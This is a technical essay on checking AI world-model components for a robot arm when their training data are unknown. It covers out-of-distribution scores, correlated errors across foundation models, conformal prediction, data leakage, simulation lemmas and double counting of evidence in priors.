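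Researchers trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The embeddings of the dogs overlapped heavily with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUC of only 0.537. To find out how much a better distance could help, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings from larger networks, using labels of familiar and unfamiliar that a real detector would not have. With the largest network, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUC on a difficult set of pictures.

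Another part of the error comes from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful directions of the embedding raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the useful directions differed for each kind of unfamiliar picture, and a builder does not know in advance which kind will appear.

Uncertainty scores did worse. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks. The scores were also high for many familiar pictures, because a photograph of several objects has more than one correct label.

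Li and colleagues also object to Bayesian methods and ensembles because, as the training data grow, the posterior narrows around one set of weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, even on inputs unlike anything in the data. In the sliding mug example, recording a thousand times as many slides at the same low speeds would cut the straight-line model's variance at x = 10 from 7.14 to 0.007, but the prediction would be just as wrong. However, this effect depends on the model being rigid. A model flexible enough to fit any curve stays uncertain beyond the data, however many low-speed slides a developer records. Li and colleagues' experiment used a rigid model, a linear layer on fixed features. Large networks fall somewhere between these two cases, so the objection is a serious reason to doubt their uncertainty estimates but doesn't prove that the estimates fail.

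Since the arm's component is a generative model, a verifier might use the probability density p(x) it assigns to an input x to judge whether x is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point out that the probability of x being unfamiliar depends on the ratio between its density under the unfamiliar distribution and p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. In their example, familiar data follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar data follow one around 2. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the same density to −2 and 2, although almost all the unfamiliar data are positive. Detecting unfamiliar data by this density gives an AUC of about 0.86, while ranking inputs by x gives 0.92.

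A verifier, however, needs to detect large errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. A high uncertainty score for a cluttered photograph counts as a mistake in these experiments, but refusing the photograph may be sensible if the component often gets cluttered scenes wrong. So the evidence that uncertainty scores fail to detect new distributions is stronger than the evidence that they fail to predict errors.

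The claim that some error is irreducible also deserves some scepticism, because the test used a linear classifier on one layer. Keser and colleagues found that a monitor's results can depend heavily on how it models the embeddings. With the larger Grounding DINO network and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a simple mixture of normal distributions also accepted 58% of the images with pasted objects, while the neural density accepted 2% using the same embeddings. On real rain, however, the neural density still accepted 35% of the unfamiliar images.

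The argument about missing information still holds, and it is a problem for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent, so a filter that works on the latent must make the same decision for both. Keser and colleagues succeeded with a narrow reference set and with changes that were visible in the embedding. A component trained on much of the web has no such narrow set of familiar scenes, and the difference that makes a state unsafe may be small.

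### Errors that models share

A verifier could also compare several foundation models from different companies. It would need only access to the models, not a corpus. Agreement among the models would be excellent evidence only if their errors were independent. In that case, three models that each made a serious error on 1% of inputs would all fail together on one input in a million.

Errors are least likely to be independent in models fine-tuned from the same base. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data, the copies tend to rely on the same pretraining. Ten kitchen simulators built on one video model could agree in their predictions about a child on a stool because they all inherited the same mistake from that model.

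*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studies how to restore the missing diversity among models. For many tasks, plotting different models' accuracy on unfamiliar data against their accuracy on familiar data gives points close to a line. How often pairs of models agree follows the same line if the models are diverse enough. Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a tester can use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled data.

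The team fine-tuned many copies of the same base model and varied one thing at a time. With CLIP on corrupted images, the accuracy estimates were off by 15% on average when each copy started with a different random output layer. When the copies differed only in the order of the training data or in which subset of it they used, the errors were 37% and 36%, because the copies agreed too much on the unfamiliar images. On language tasks, combining different base models also gave enough diversity.

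This method helps predict a model's accuracy across a whole dataset, but it doesn't show which individual predictions are wrong. It also needs labelled familiar data, and the linear relationship it relies on does not always exist, as with tissue images from different hospitals. A video generator's output layer is already trained, so its user can't randomise that layer without retraining it.

Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The rate was higher for models from the same company. It was also higher for more accurate models, even after accounting for company and size. One pair, from Google and the firm Writer, gave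 the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated connection between them. A verifier therefore can't establish that two models' errors are independent by checking that the models come from different companies.

The same pattern appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the models' errors are equally large, averaging the three reduces the error variance by only 15%, instead of the 67% expected if the errors were independent. This is the same reduction as averaging about 1.2 independent models, and adding more equally correlated models would never raise that number above 1.3.

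A vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes didn't show which model was right. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) also found that a majority vote scored lower than the best single model, 52.2% to 55.6%. A separate model trained to weigh the answers reached 60.3%, but training it required questions with known answers.

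However, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus among independently trained models can select correct answers better than models trained specially to grade reasoning. It identifies low correlation between the models' errors as the decisive condition. To check that condition, a tester has to know which answers are wrong. For example, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one of them is wrong.

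All these results are about language models. For video generators, *CaliBench* found that performance depended much more on the scene than on the model. This could be because the models share weaknesses or because some scenes are harder.

### Why a ranking is not a bound

Several of these scores can rank inputs by risk. The evidence is strongest for distance in feature space, when the builder has a narrow reference set and the danger changes how the scene looks. Ensembles and perturbed weights work for some failures, while repeated samples and trained confidence give a weaker ranking. An engineer could use any of these scores to decide which scenes to record next or when the arm should slow down.

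A bound also requires a scale. If all of the component's errors were ten times larger, every AUC and correlation would stay the same, but ε would have to be ten times larger. This is why the networks could do badly even on the images from India that ranked as most familiar.

Converting a detection rate into a failure probability also requires knowing how often dangerous inputs occur, which the score does not include. Suppose a monitor for the arm worked as well as the one for objects on the road, accepting 95% of ordinary inputs and 16% of dangerous ones. If one input in a thousand is dangerous and the component is wrong on all of those, then about 0.00017 of the accepted inputs have a wrong prediction. That is 17 times the per-step error of 0.00001 that the arm needed. If one input in a hundred is dangerous, the rate is ten times higher, even though the monitor and its AUC are the same.

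The policy also affects which inputs occur. Training inside the simulator rewards the policy for movements that look safe there, and some of them will look safe only because both the component and the score are wrong. A ranking that works on randomly chosen scenes may fail on the scenes that such a policy leads to. To choose t, someone therefore has to run the arm under the conditions of use and measure how large the errors are at each level of u.

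## Calibrating on fresh measurements

A verifier who cannot find out what data the component was trained on can still measure how often it is wrong. Engineers run the robot arm in the kitchen where it will work, record what happens, and compare the recordings with the component's predictions. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses these errors to calculate a bound on later errors that holds for any component and any training data. It assumes that the component did not train on the recordings and that later situations are of the same kind as the recorded ones.

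### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents it with proofs. The method starts from a trained model, a calibration set of n inputs x with measured outcomes y, and an error rate α that the user accepts.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the outcome disagrees with the model, such as the distance between the predicted and the measured outcome.
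2. Compute the score of every calibration point.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return the set of all outcomes whose score is at most q.

The theorem states that the true outcome lies in this set with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable. Points are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely, which is true of independent draws from the same distribution.

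The proof uses only the ranks of the n + 1 scores, including the new point's. Because every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. If it is among the k smallest of all the scores, it is also no larger than q. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so even a very inaccurate model has the same guarantee, but its q is large.

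The component predicts that a mug released at speed x slides 2.57x, but the true distance is x². An engineer who knows neither the true formula nor the training data records nine slides at speeds that occur in the arm's normal work, from 1.2 to 4. The errors range from 0.1 to 5.7. With α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so q is the largest of the nine errors and the set for a new slide is 2.57x ± 5.7. At x = 4 the set runs from 4.6 to 16.0 and just includes the true distance of 16. The attribution formula had given a standard deviation of only 1.07 for the same prediction.

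To use such sets in the arm program, the verifier replaces the line that samples one scene with a check of every scene in the set. This fits what Dalrymple and colleagues want, which is for world models to allow too many outcomes rather than too few. However, the user chooses only α, and the measurements determine q. If q is so large that every set includes a scene with a crushed hand, the guarantee still holds but is useless.

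Unlike the distance bound, conformal prediction also works when outcomes are random. It compares the prediction with the observed outcome, so it doesn't require the true probabilities. But if a stack of cups falls three times in ten, a prediction set with α = 0.1 will usually have to include both a fallen and a standing stack, and the verifier must then allow for both.

The method can supply the scale that uncertainty estimates lack. If the score is the error divided by an uncertainty estimate u(x), the set becomes the prediction ± q·u(x). An estimate that is ten times too small simply leads to a q that is ten times larger. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, use measured errors to choose a threshold on u directly. A generative model sharpens a blurry picture, and their method marks the pixels a user can trust, which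 are those where repeated samples vary by less than t. They pick the largest t for which

(1/(n + 1)) · (sum of the worst errors inside the n calibration masks + 3) ≤ α

The 3 is the largest possible error on the scale and is used in place of the next picture's unknown error. The expected worst error inside the next mask is then at most α. In tests on photographs, the actual error stayed just below α. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it would also work on a closed video model.

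Pretrained models have an advantage in calibration because their users can use nearly all their own data for it. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, compared pretrained forecasters with models that needed part of the data for training. The pretrained forecasters gave more reliable intervals when data were scarce, and their calibration was more stable.

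### How many measurements a small error rate takes

Since k cannot exceed n, the calibration set needs at least

n ≥ 1/α − 1

points. With fewer, the set has to include every possible outcome. An error rate of 0.1% takes 999 points, and the arm's per-step rate of 0.00001 takes 99,999.

At ten frames a second, the arm records 99,999 frames in less than three hours. But frames from one afternoon resemble each other much more than they resemble a frame from next month, so they are not exchangeable with it. The engineers could take one random frame from each of 99,999 separate episodes. Or they could treat a whole one-minute episode as a single point and score it by its worst frame. A failure rate of one in ten thousand per episode would then require 9,999 episodes, or about 167 hours of recording, which is practical. But q might be so large that the set excludes almost nothing, because the component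 would have to predict 600 frames from the first one, and a person at a table can do many different things in a minute.

Some methods handle dependent steps, but they need other assumptions. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) gives finite-sample bounds for forecasts from a single series if the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time.

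The theorem's 1 − α is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, but they have only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of the real coverage for independent data. With 999 points and α = 0.001, the real error rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, using the largest calibration error as q, the verifier needs 2,995 points. The remaining 5% is the failure probability δ of a support-restricted guarantee.

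### Single inputs and rare situations

Statisticians call this kind of coverage marginal, because it averages over all inputs. Suppose a child stands beside the table in one episode out of 2,000. With α = 0.001, the component could be wrong in every one of those episodes without violating the guarantee.

A guarantee for each input separately would be much better, but it is impossible without further assumptions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee must include any given outcome, however absurd, with probability at least 1 − α. The proof takes an input x and an absurd outcome y, and compares our world with a second one that is the same except that each new input has a tiny probability p of being exactly x, with outcome y. In the second world, y is the only outcome that ever follows x, so the method must include it with probability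 at least 1 − α. But n calibration points from that world are indistinguishable from points from ours with probability at least 1 − np. Since p can be as small as one likes, the method must include y with probability at least 1 − α in our world too.

The engineers can get a guarantee for each group of inputs by dividing the inputs into groups before they look at the calibration scores and computing a separate q for each group. Each group then has an error rate of at most α, but each needs its own 1/α − 1 calibration points. For an error rate of at most 0.1% in episodes with a child, the engineers need 999 such episodes. At a rate of one in 2,000 episodes, collecting them takes almost four years of continuous operation. They could stage the scenes with actors or props, as the Veo team did with its hand test, but then the guarantee would cover only staged scenes.

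One useful group is the set of inputs with u(x) ≤ t, for a threshold t fixed in advance. Calibrating on this group proves the relation between uncertainty and error that could not be established from the scores alone.

### The distance bound on measured points

The distance bound does hold for every input in its region. Since its derivation uses only known errors at known points, a verifier can replace the training points with its own measurements and get the same result,

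‖E(z)‖ ≤ L·b + e

where b, the largest gap, and e, the largest known error, now refer to the measured points. This is possible in spite of the impossibility theorem because L is an additional assumption. It limits how fast the error can change, which rules out the imaginary world where one input has an absurd outcome and its neighbours behave normally.

The verifier can also choose where to measure. In the one-variable example of Knuth and colleagues, the bound was about 0.186. If the verifier halves the gaps with new measurements and finds no larger error, the bound falls to 0.1919 × 0.1817 + 0.1161, or about 0.151. More measurements can bring it close to 0.116 but no lower, because the component makes an error of that size.

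Halving the gaps between points on a line takes about twice as many points. For the simulated quadrotor, which has twelve variables and already required nine million points, it would take about 2¹² = 4,096 times as many. The bound also still requires outcomes to be deterministic, so for the arm program it suits rigid objects much better than people.

Measured points that the component trained on are a problem only for estimating L. If a component has memorised its training clips and the verifier estimates L from them, every error is zero, so every slope between errors is zero and the bound is zero, even if the component predicts badly between the clips. The verifier therefore has to estimate L from pairs of points that the component did not train on.

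### Calibration data the component has already seen

Conformal prediction is more exposed to this problem. Training lowers error on items in the corpus, so a leaked calibration clip gets a smaller score than a new clip would. These smaller scores lower the threshold q, which makes the prediction sets too narrow for new situations.

*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analyses calibration sets in which a fraction of the scores comes from a different distribution. If those scores tend to be larger than the rest, q rises and coverage stays at or above the target, but the prediction sets get wider. If they tend to be smaller, as they do for leaked clips, coverage can fall below the target.

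Adame and colleagues give a bound on the harm. If n_new of the n calibration points are new to the model and the rest have leaked, the error rate on new inputs is at most

α · (n + 1) / (n_new + 1)

They prove it for their picture masks and state that split conformal prediction in general has the same robustness. An example with n = 1,000 and α = 0.1 shows why. The procedure places q so that about 100 of the 1,000 scores lie above it. In the worst case, 200 leaked clips all have scores near zero, so those 100 scores all come from the 800 new clips. That is one in eight, which matches the formula's 0.125. Clarkson and colleagues' result gives the same number if every leaked score lies below q. With 500 leaked clips the bound is 0.20, and with 900 it is 0.99, which is too high to be useful.

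A verifier that wants an error rate of at most α, and knows an upper limit on the number of leaked points, can correct for them by running the procedure at a setting below α. For example, if up to 200 of 1,000 clips are leaked, a setting of 0.08 keeps the error rate at or below 0.1. The corrected procedure still needs at least 1/α − 1 new points, because in the worst case the leaked points don't help at all.

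The number of leaked points is hard to determine, because membership inference is too weak to count them and developers seldom disclose how their corpora overlap with public test sets. The problem is common among forecasting models. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 pretrained forecasters. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. A collection of Australian electricity figures was training data for two of the models and supposedly unseen test data for two others.

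Dataset names don't reliably reveal such overlaps, because people rescale, resample and rename datasets as they pass them on. Solar power data from Alabama, for example, appears in several repositories, sampled at intervals from five minutes to a week. Video would be even harder to trace, since uploaders crop clips and change their speed.

Meyer and colleagues also discuss an experiment that compared two versions of Moirai, a pretrained forecaster. The original version had trained on 0.1% of a new evaluation set, and the other had trained on none of it. The original's average percentage error was 8 points lower for short forecasts and 29 points lower for long ones. The difference was 4 points for the smallest model and 34 for the largest. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because the two versions had different training corpora. Still, the larger difference for the largest model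 is worrying for web-scale components, which are much larger than any of these forecasters.

### Data from after the training cutoff

The obvious remedy is to calibrate on data recorded after the developer trained the component. Meyer and colleagues recommend this for forecasting, with every test observation later than the last training observation of any model in the comparison. Holding back only the series that the model has to predict is not enough, because other series from the same period can reveal what happened during that time.

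One of their examples uses passenger numbers from public transport in Madrid, with the metro figures left out of the training data. The average error on the metro was 439 when the bus, road and train figures in the training data stopped at the start of the test period, and 248 when they continued through it. Meyer and colleagues found a smaller effect in stock prices. They trained a small network on seven national indices and had it predict an eighth, the American S&P 500, through the crash of early 2020. With the other indices' 2020 prices in the training data, the average error up to the start of May was about 190 instead of 217, and the network did better in eight of ten runs. There was no difference for the rest of the year. The 2020 prices made up only 1,600 of some 205,000 training observations.

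A calibration set can resemble the training data and still be usable. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the calibration points and the new point must be exchangeable given the pretraining data. If the corpus contains a million kitchens, the component will do well on both calibration kitchens and later ones, so the measured error rate is fair. Leakage occurs when the calibration data are closer to the corpus than later inputs will be. For example, a forecaster tested on 2020 benefits from having trained on other series from 2020, but when it forecasts next year, it will not have trained on any series from that year.

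A cutoff date solves only part of the problem. The verifier has to trust the developer's date, which should cover fine-tuning as well as pretraining. A clip uploaded after the cutoff may show footage that has been online for a decade. If the verifier publishes a calibration set, it can end up in the next model's training data, and each new version of the component needs a new calibration anyway. The engineers can avoid most of these problems by making their own recordings in the kitchen where the arm works and keeping them private.

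A calibration set also becomes outdated. In the month after the cutoff, the world still looks much as it did in the corpus. Two years later, people own different appliances, and the component may make more errors than the calibration showed, even though nothing has leaked into the training data.

### When the planner leaves the calibration set

The policy that controls the arm causes a faster change. In the mug example, the engineer calibrated at speeds up to 4. Suppose a planner then looks for the quickest way to send a mug along a table that ends at 50. At a release speed of 10, the conformal set reaches only to 31.4, so the movement counts as safe under the calibrated model, but the mug slides 100. Random drift would seldom produce such a case, but a planner easily can because it searches for good predicted results.

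Even an accidental change in the data can sharply reduce coverage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) trained five models to diagnose chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in India, and calibrated them on 60 of its patients with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on other patients from the same dataset, but between 21% and 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The test was deliberately harsh. The disease was much rarer in the Boston group, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing there and were filled in with typical values from the Indian data. But the prediction sets gave little sign of the problem. The logistic regression model's sets contained exactly one diagnosis for every Boston patient. These diagnoses were right for 23.7% of the patients, which is exactly the share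 who had the disease, so the model had probably diagnosed all of them with it.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much a shift can reduce coverage. For independent points, the loss is at most twice the average total variation distance between the calibration points and the new point, where total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose a planner behaves as it did in the calibration data, except that it spends 1% of its steps on a new movement. The distance is 0.01, so the loss can be almost 0.02. That lowers a 90% coverage guarantee only to about 88%, but it raises a guaranteed error rate of 0.1% to about 2%. A sharper version of the bound compares only the distributions of the errors, so a new tablecloth doesn't weaken the guarantee if the component predicts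 just as well with it.

If the shift is known, reweighting can correct for it. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Tibshirani and others that weights each calibration point by the density of its input in use divided by the density of that input in the calibration data. The method assumes that the frequency of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for a given input does not. This is reasonable for the arm as long as the input includes everything that affects the outcome. The input doesn't include the table's friction, so the assumption fails if someone waxes the table.

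Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration clips show a hard push, but the planner pushes hard half the time. Each of the 10 clips then gets a weight of 50, and the other 990 share a weight of 500. The method also reserves the new input's weight for an unknown, possibly enormous error. For a hard push, that weight is 50 out of 1,050, or 4.8%, so at any α below 4.8% the set must include every outcome. For a release speed of 10, which never occurs in the calibration data, the ratio is infinite and reweighting doesn't help.

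A cruder correction needs only a limit on the ratio. If the planner never chooses any kind of input more than B times as often as it occurs in the calibration data, its error rate is at most B·α. With B = 10, achieving the arm's error rate of 0.00001 would take 999,999 calibration points. Enforcing such a limit on camera frames would be hard because it requires estimating their density.

For gradual, unknown changes, Barber and colleagues use weights that the engineer fixes in advance, for example by multiplying a point's weight by 0.99 for every step into the past. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. But with a factor of 0.99, the weights never add up to more than 99, however much data there is, so the method cannot give a useful prediction set for an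 error rate below 1%. A rate of 0.1% needs a factor of at least 0.999, which makes the method slower to adapt to a change.

Another approach widens the sets after misses and narrows them after successes. *conformalForecast* (2026), a software package for such methods, distinguishes their long-run guarantee from coverage in every period or along a whole forecast path. The long-run guarantee doesn't imply either of these. For example, an arm that is right for 99 days and wrong throughout the hundredth has a long-run error rate of 1%. Some methods cover whole paths, but *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several related conformal methods, including one for whole paths, have not been evaluated on pretrained forecasters.

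The most dependable correction is to fix the policy first and then calibrate on episodes in which that policy controls the real arm. If the kitchen and its users stay the same, later episodes are exchangeable with these. But engineers who have recorded 9,999 such episodes could simply count the collisions. By the same argument about ranks, the probability that n episodes pass without a collision and the next one has one is at most 1/(n + 1). A proof based on episode-level calibration cannot give a smaller bound, because α must also be at least 1/(n + 1). The recordings are still more useful than a count, since the same measured errors can be reused for a second safety specification, such as one about spilled hot water. Reusing them for a second policy, however, requires one of the corrections above, and the main reason to have a world model was to check new policies before they run on the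 real arm.

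## What a verifier can claim when the training data are unknown

A proof about the arm program applies only to simulated kitchens. To extend it to a real kitchen, the verifier needs to know how far the component's predictions can be from what really happens and how these errors add up over many steps. Neither requires knowing the training corpus, but the corpus does matter when the program conditions on data that the component was trained on.

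### From the simulated arm to the real one

Suppose that for every input in the trusted region, the component's distribution over the next scene is within a total variation distance ε of the true one, so that no event's probability differs by more than ε. If the component gives a stack of cups a 0.30 probability of falling and the true probability is 0.35, the distance is 0.05. To simulate both outcomes together, we can draw one number uniformly between 0 and 1 and let the simulated stack fall if it is below 0.30 and the real one fall if it is below 0.35. The outcomes differ only when the number is between these thresholds, which happens 5% of the time. Samples from any two distributions at distance ε can be paired in this way so that they differ with probability ε.

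Now imagine the simulated arm and the real one running side by side with paired samples, from the same starting photo. As long as the runs have been identical so far and are inside the region, they separate at the next step with probability at most ε. The probability that they stay together for T steps, or until both leave the region, is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. If they stay together, the real arm can harm someone or leave the region only if the simulated arm does the same. This gives

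true risk ≤ modelled probability of harm or of leaving the region + 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

and since 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ is never more than T·ε,

true risk ≤ modelled probability of harm or of leaving the region + T·ε

Take ten seconds of work, or 100 steps. Suppose the verifier proves that the simulated arm harms someone with probability at most 0.001 and leaves the region with probability at most 0.004, and that ε is 0.0001. The bound is

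0.001 + 0.004 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.015

Two-thirds of this comes from the component's error. Even if the simulated arm were perfectly safe, a bound of one in ten thousand for these ten seconds would require an ε of at most 0.000001.

Researchers call results of this kind simulation lemmas. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the linear form and caps it at 1, the largest possible probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the exact form and show that it cannot be improved. The linear form is nearly exact in the example but too pessimistic when errors are large. For 600 steps with an ε of 0.001, it adds 0.6, while the exact form adds 0.45. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, applied to the arm, the component predicts that a person never reaches into the arm's path, but the real person does so with probability ε at each step. The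 modelled risk is then zero and the true risk is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training better simulators, because the analysis cannot be made any tighter.

The bound assumes the rest of the program is correct. An error in the `move` line or in the collision test would add its own term to the bound. If the verifier estimated ε from a finite sample, the result is also subject to that estimate's failure probability δ.

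### Why an average error is not enough

Calibration limits only the component's average error, but the derivation assumed an error of at most ε at every input in the region. If a policy steers towards the rare inputs that the component gets wrong, the bound can be false.

The verifier also cannot measure ε directly, because each recording shows only one outcome. If the verifier replaces the component's distribution with conformal prediction sets, ε becomes the probability that the real scene falls outside the set. The real run then stays inside the sets for T steps with probability at least 1 − T·ε. The modelled risk becomes the highest risk that any choice of scenes from the sets could produce, which may be much higher than before.

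To extend a claim about an average to every input, the verifier has to assume something about the inputs that nobody measured. The verifier could assume smoothness, as Knuth and colleagues do for their robots, but a person may react very differently to two movements that look almost the same.

A verifier can also require only that the model's error be small on average. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) proves a version of the lemma in which the error at each step is averaged over the states reached by then in either the real run or the simulated one, whichever the verifier chooses. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages over states that the policy visits inside the model. A verifier can generate as many of these as it likes, but it can't measure the error in them, because nobody can put a real kitchen into each simulated state to see what happens next. Averaging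 over the real run avoids this problem, but the verifier must then assume that the calibration inputs have the same distribution as the inputs the arm will meet.

That assumption holds if the same policy controls the arm in the same kitchen. If a new policy produces each kind of input at most B times as often as in calibration, the last term becomes T·B·ε. With B = 10, the bound in the example rises from 0.015 to 0.105.

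*When to Trust Your Model* instead limits how much the new policy's actions differ from those of the policy that collected the data. If the total variation distance between them is at most ε_π in every state, the same reasoning gives a last term of T·(ε + 2ε_π). One ε_π accounts for the difference between the two policies in the real kitchen, and the other for comparing the old policy there with the new one in the simulation. For a policy that acts differently on 1% of steps, the term is 100 × 0.0201, or 2.01, which is too large to constrain a probability. To keep the policy change from adding more than 0.01, the new policy could differ on only one step in 20,000. This makes it hard to check new policies in simulation.

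With these assumptions, the verifier can state a claim for the whole program:

*In ten seconds of work in this kitchen, with this policy and this version of the component, the arm harms someone with probability at most 0.015, provided that the component's average error at each step, over the inputs the arm meets, is at most 0.0001 and the rest of the program is correct.*

The claim refers to the inputs the arm meets and does not mention the training corpus. Those inputs are hard to specify, but the engineers can record what happens in the kitchen, whereas they cannot inspect another company's data to find out which inputs are near it.

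### Counting the same evidence twice

Unknown training data can still make the modelled probability of harm too low. A probabilistic program estimates the properties of a particular table or gripper by conditioning on observations. If its prior comes from a pretrained component whose training data included those same observations, the program counts them twice.

Suppose the program needs θ, the probability that the gripper keeps hold of a wet mug. The builder starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and conditions on ten public recordings in which the gripper held the mug eight times. The posterior density is proportional to

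θ⁸(1 − θ)²

which has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.120. Now suppose the builder takes the prior from a foundation model that learned everything there was to learn from the same ten recordings. The model's prior is already the posterior above. Conditioning on the recordings again gives

θ¹⁶(1 − θ)⁴

and the standard deviation falls to 0.087. The probability that the mug slips more often than it holds falls from 3.3% to 0.4%, although nobody has made an eleventh recording.

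Holcblat and Grønneberg (2015) explain in *On econometric inference and multiple use of the same data* that applying Bayes' rule again to data an analyst has already used should change nothing. The data are by then known and fixed, so their probability given everything known is 1 for every θ. An `observe` line instead multiplies by the ordinary likelihood, as if the recordings were new.

A builder who knows which data went into the prior can correct for counting them twice. Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017), in *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors*, describe a method by Darnieder that divides the posterior by the probability, given θ, of the data summary used in the prior. Here the summary is "eight out of ten". Its probability is proportional to θ⁸(1 − θ)², so the division removes the second count and restores the standard deviation of 0.120. If the model had trained on only five of the recordings,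 the correct divisor would be different, and without the corpus the builder cannot know which to use. Egidi and colleagues also discuss a prior's effective sample size, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. A builder can estimate that this number is about ten for the model's prior, but cannot tell from the estimate which observations the model used.

The risk arises whenever builders use a language model as a prior and combine it with observations, as *LaMPP* (2023) did with GPT-3. *AutoElicit* (2024) checked whether its language model had memorised the test datasets. The model could complete the first few rows with some success, but not random rows. This is some evidence that it had not memorised exact copies, but a model can also learn a dataset's main result from a tutorial without seeing any of the rows.

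The best evidence on such priors comes from *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026). Zou and Liu asked two language models to guess the coefficients of regressions with little data. To rule out memorization, they tested only one of the models on New York housing data from after the training cutoff. That model's guesses lowered prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best classical prior, so a language model can supply knowledge about data it has not seen. On 18 other problems, such guesses helped on six and hurt on four.

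Zou and Liu also found a second way to count evidence twice. When they repeated or rephrased a question, or put it to the other company's model, the errors in the answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. A builder who treated the 20 as independent would wrongly divide the standard deviation by about 4.5. Telling a language model to allow for shared sources does not dependably fix this. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models reports of known reliability and dependence, and found that following an instruction to count each source once was not reliably associated with better answers.

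Zou and Liu correct for overconfident priors by using the observations to set how much weight the model's guess gets. This reduced the harm from bad guesses about fourfold compared with a standard weak prior. However, it works only with observations that are new to the model. If the model has memorised them, its guess fits them very well and gets far too much weight.

The safest rule is to condition only on observations that cannot have been in the corpus. The force reading in the arm program qualifies because the sensor takes it during the episode. Newly published data qualify only until later models may have trained on them. For the experiments in *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) invented new problems because models had probably trained on the standard ones. He warned others not to test later models on these new problems.

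### Designs that depend less on unknown data

Builders can also change the world model itself. Each design below removes one difficulty but gives the verifier something else to justify.

| Design | What it improves | What the verifier still has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| A set of distributions outside the trusted region | The cost of leaving the region | That the set contains the true distribution |
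| Program code written by a language model | Errors become visible and repeatable | That tests reach the situations the policy seeks out |
| A component trained on a documented corpus | Checks for leakage and double counting | The size of ε |
| A component pretrained on data from a known generator | Error relative to the generator | That the generator resembles the kitchen |

**Sets of distributions.** The arm program counts leaving the region as harm, which is the most cautious choice. A less cautious program would continue past the exit, replacing the component's single distribution with a wide set, and the verifier would use the worst distribution in the set. Suppose the arm stops as soon as it leaves the region, and engineers can show from its braking distance and people's reaching speed that at most one exit in ten leads to a collision. The 0.004 for leaving the region then becomes 0.0004,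 and the total falls from 0.015 to 0.0114. The engineers have to justify the one in ten without using the component, because its predictions have no error bound outside the region. A set wide enough to be certain to include the true distribution may allow almost anything, and then the program does no better than counting every exit as harm.

A language model can write the rules of the world as readable code, as in *PoE-World*, which makes the language model's own training data matter much less. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) lists formal verification and exact reproducibility among the advantages of this approach.

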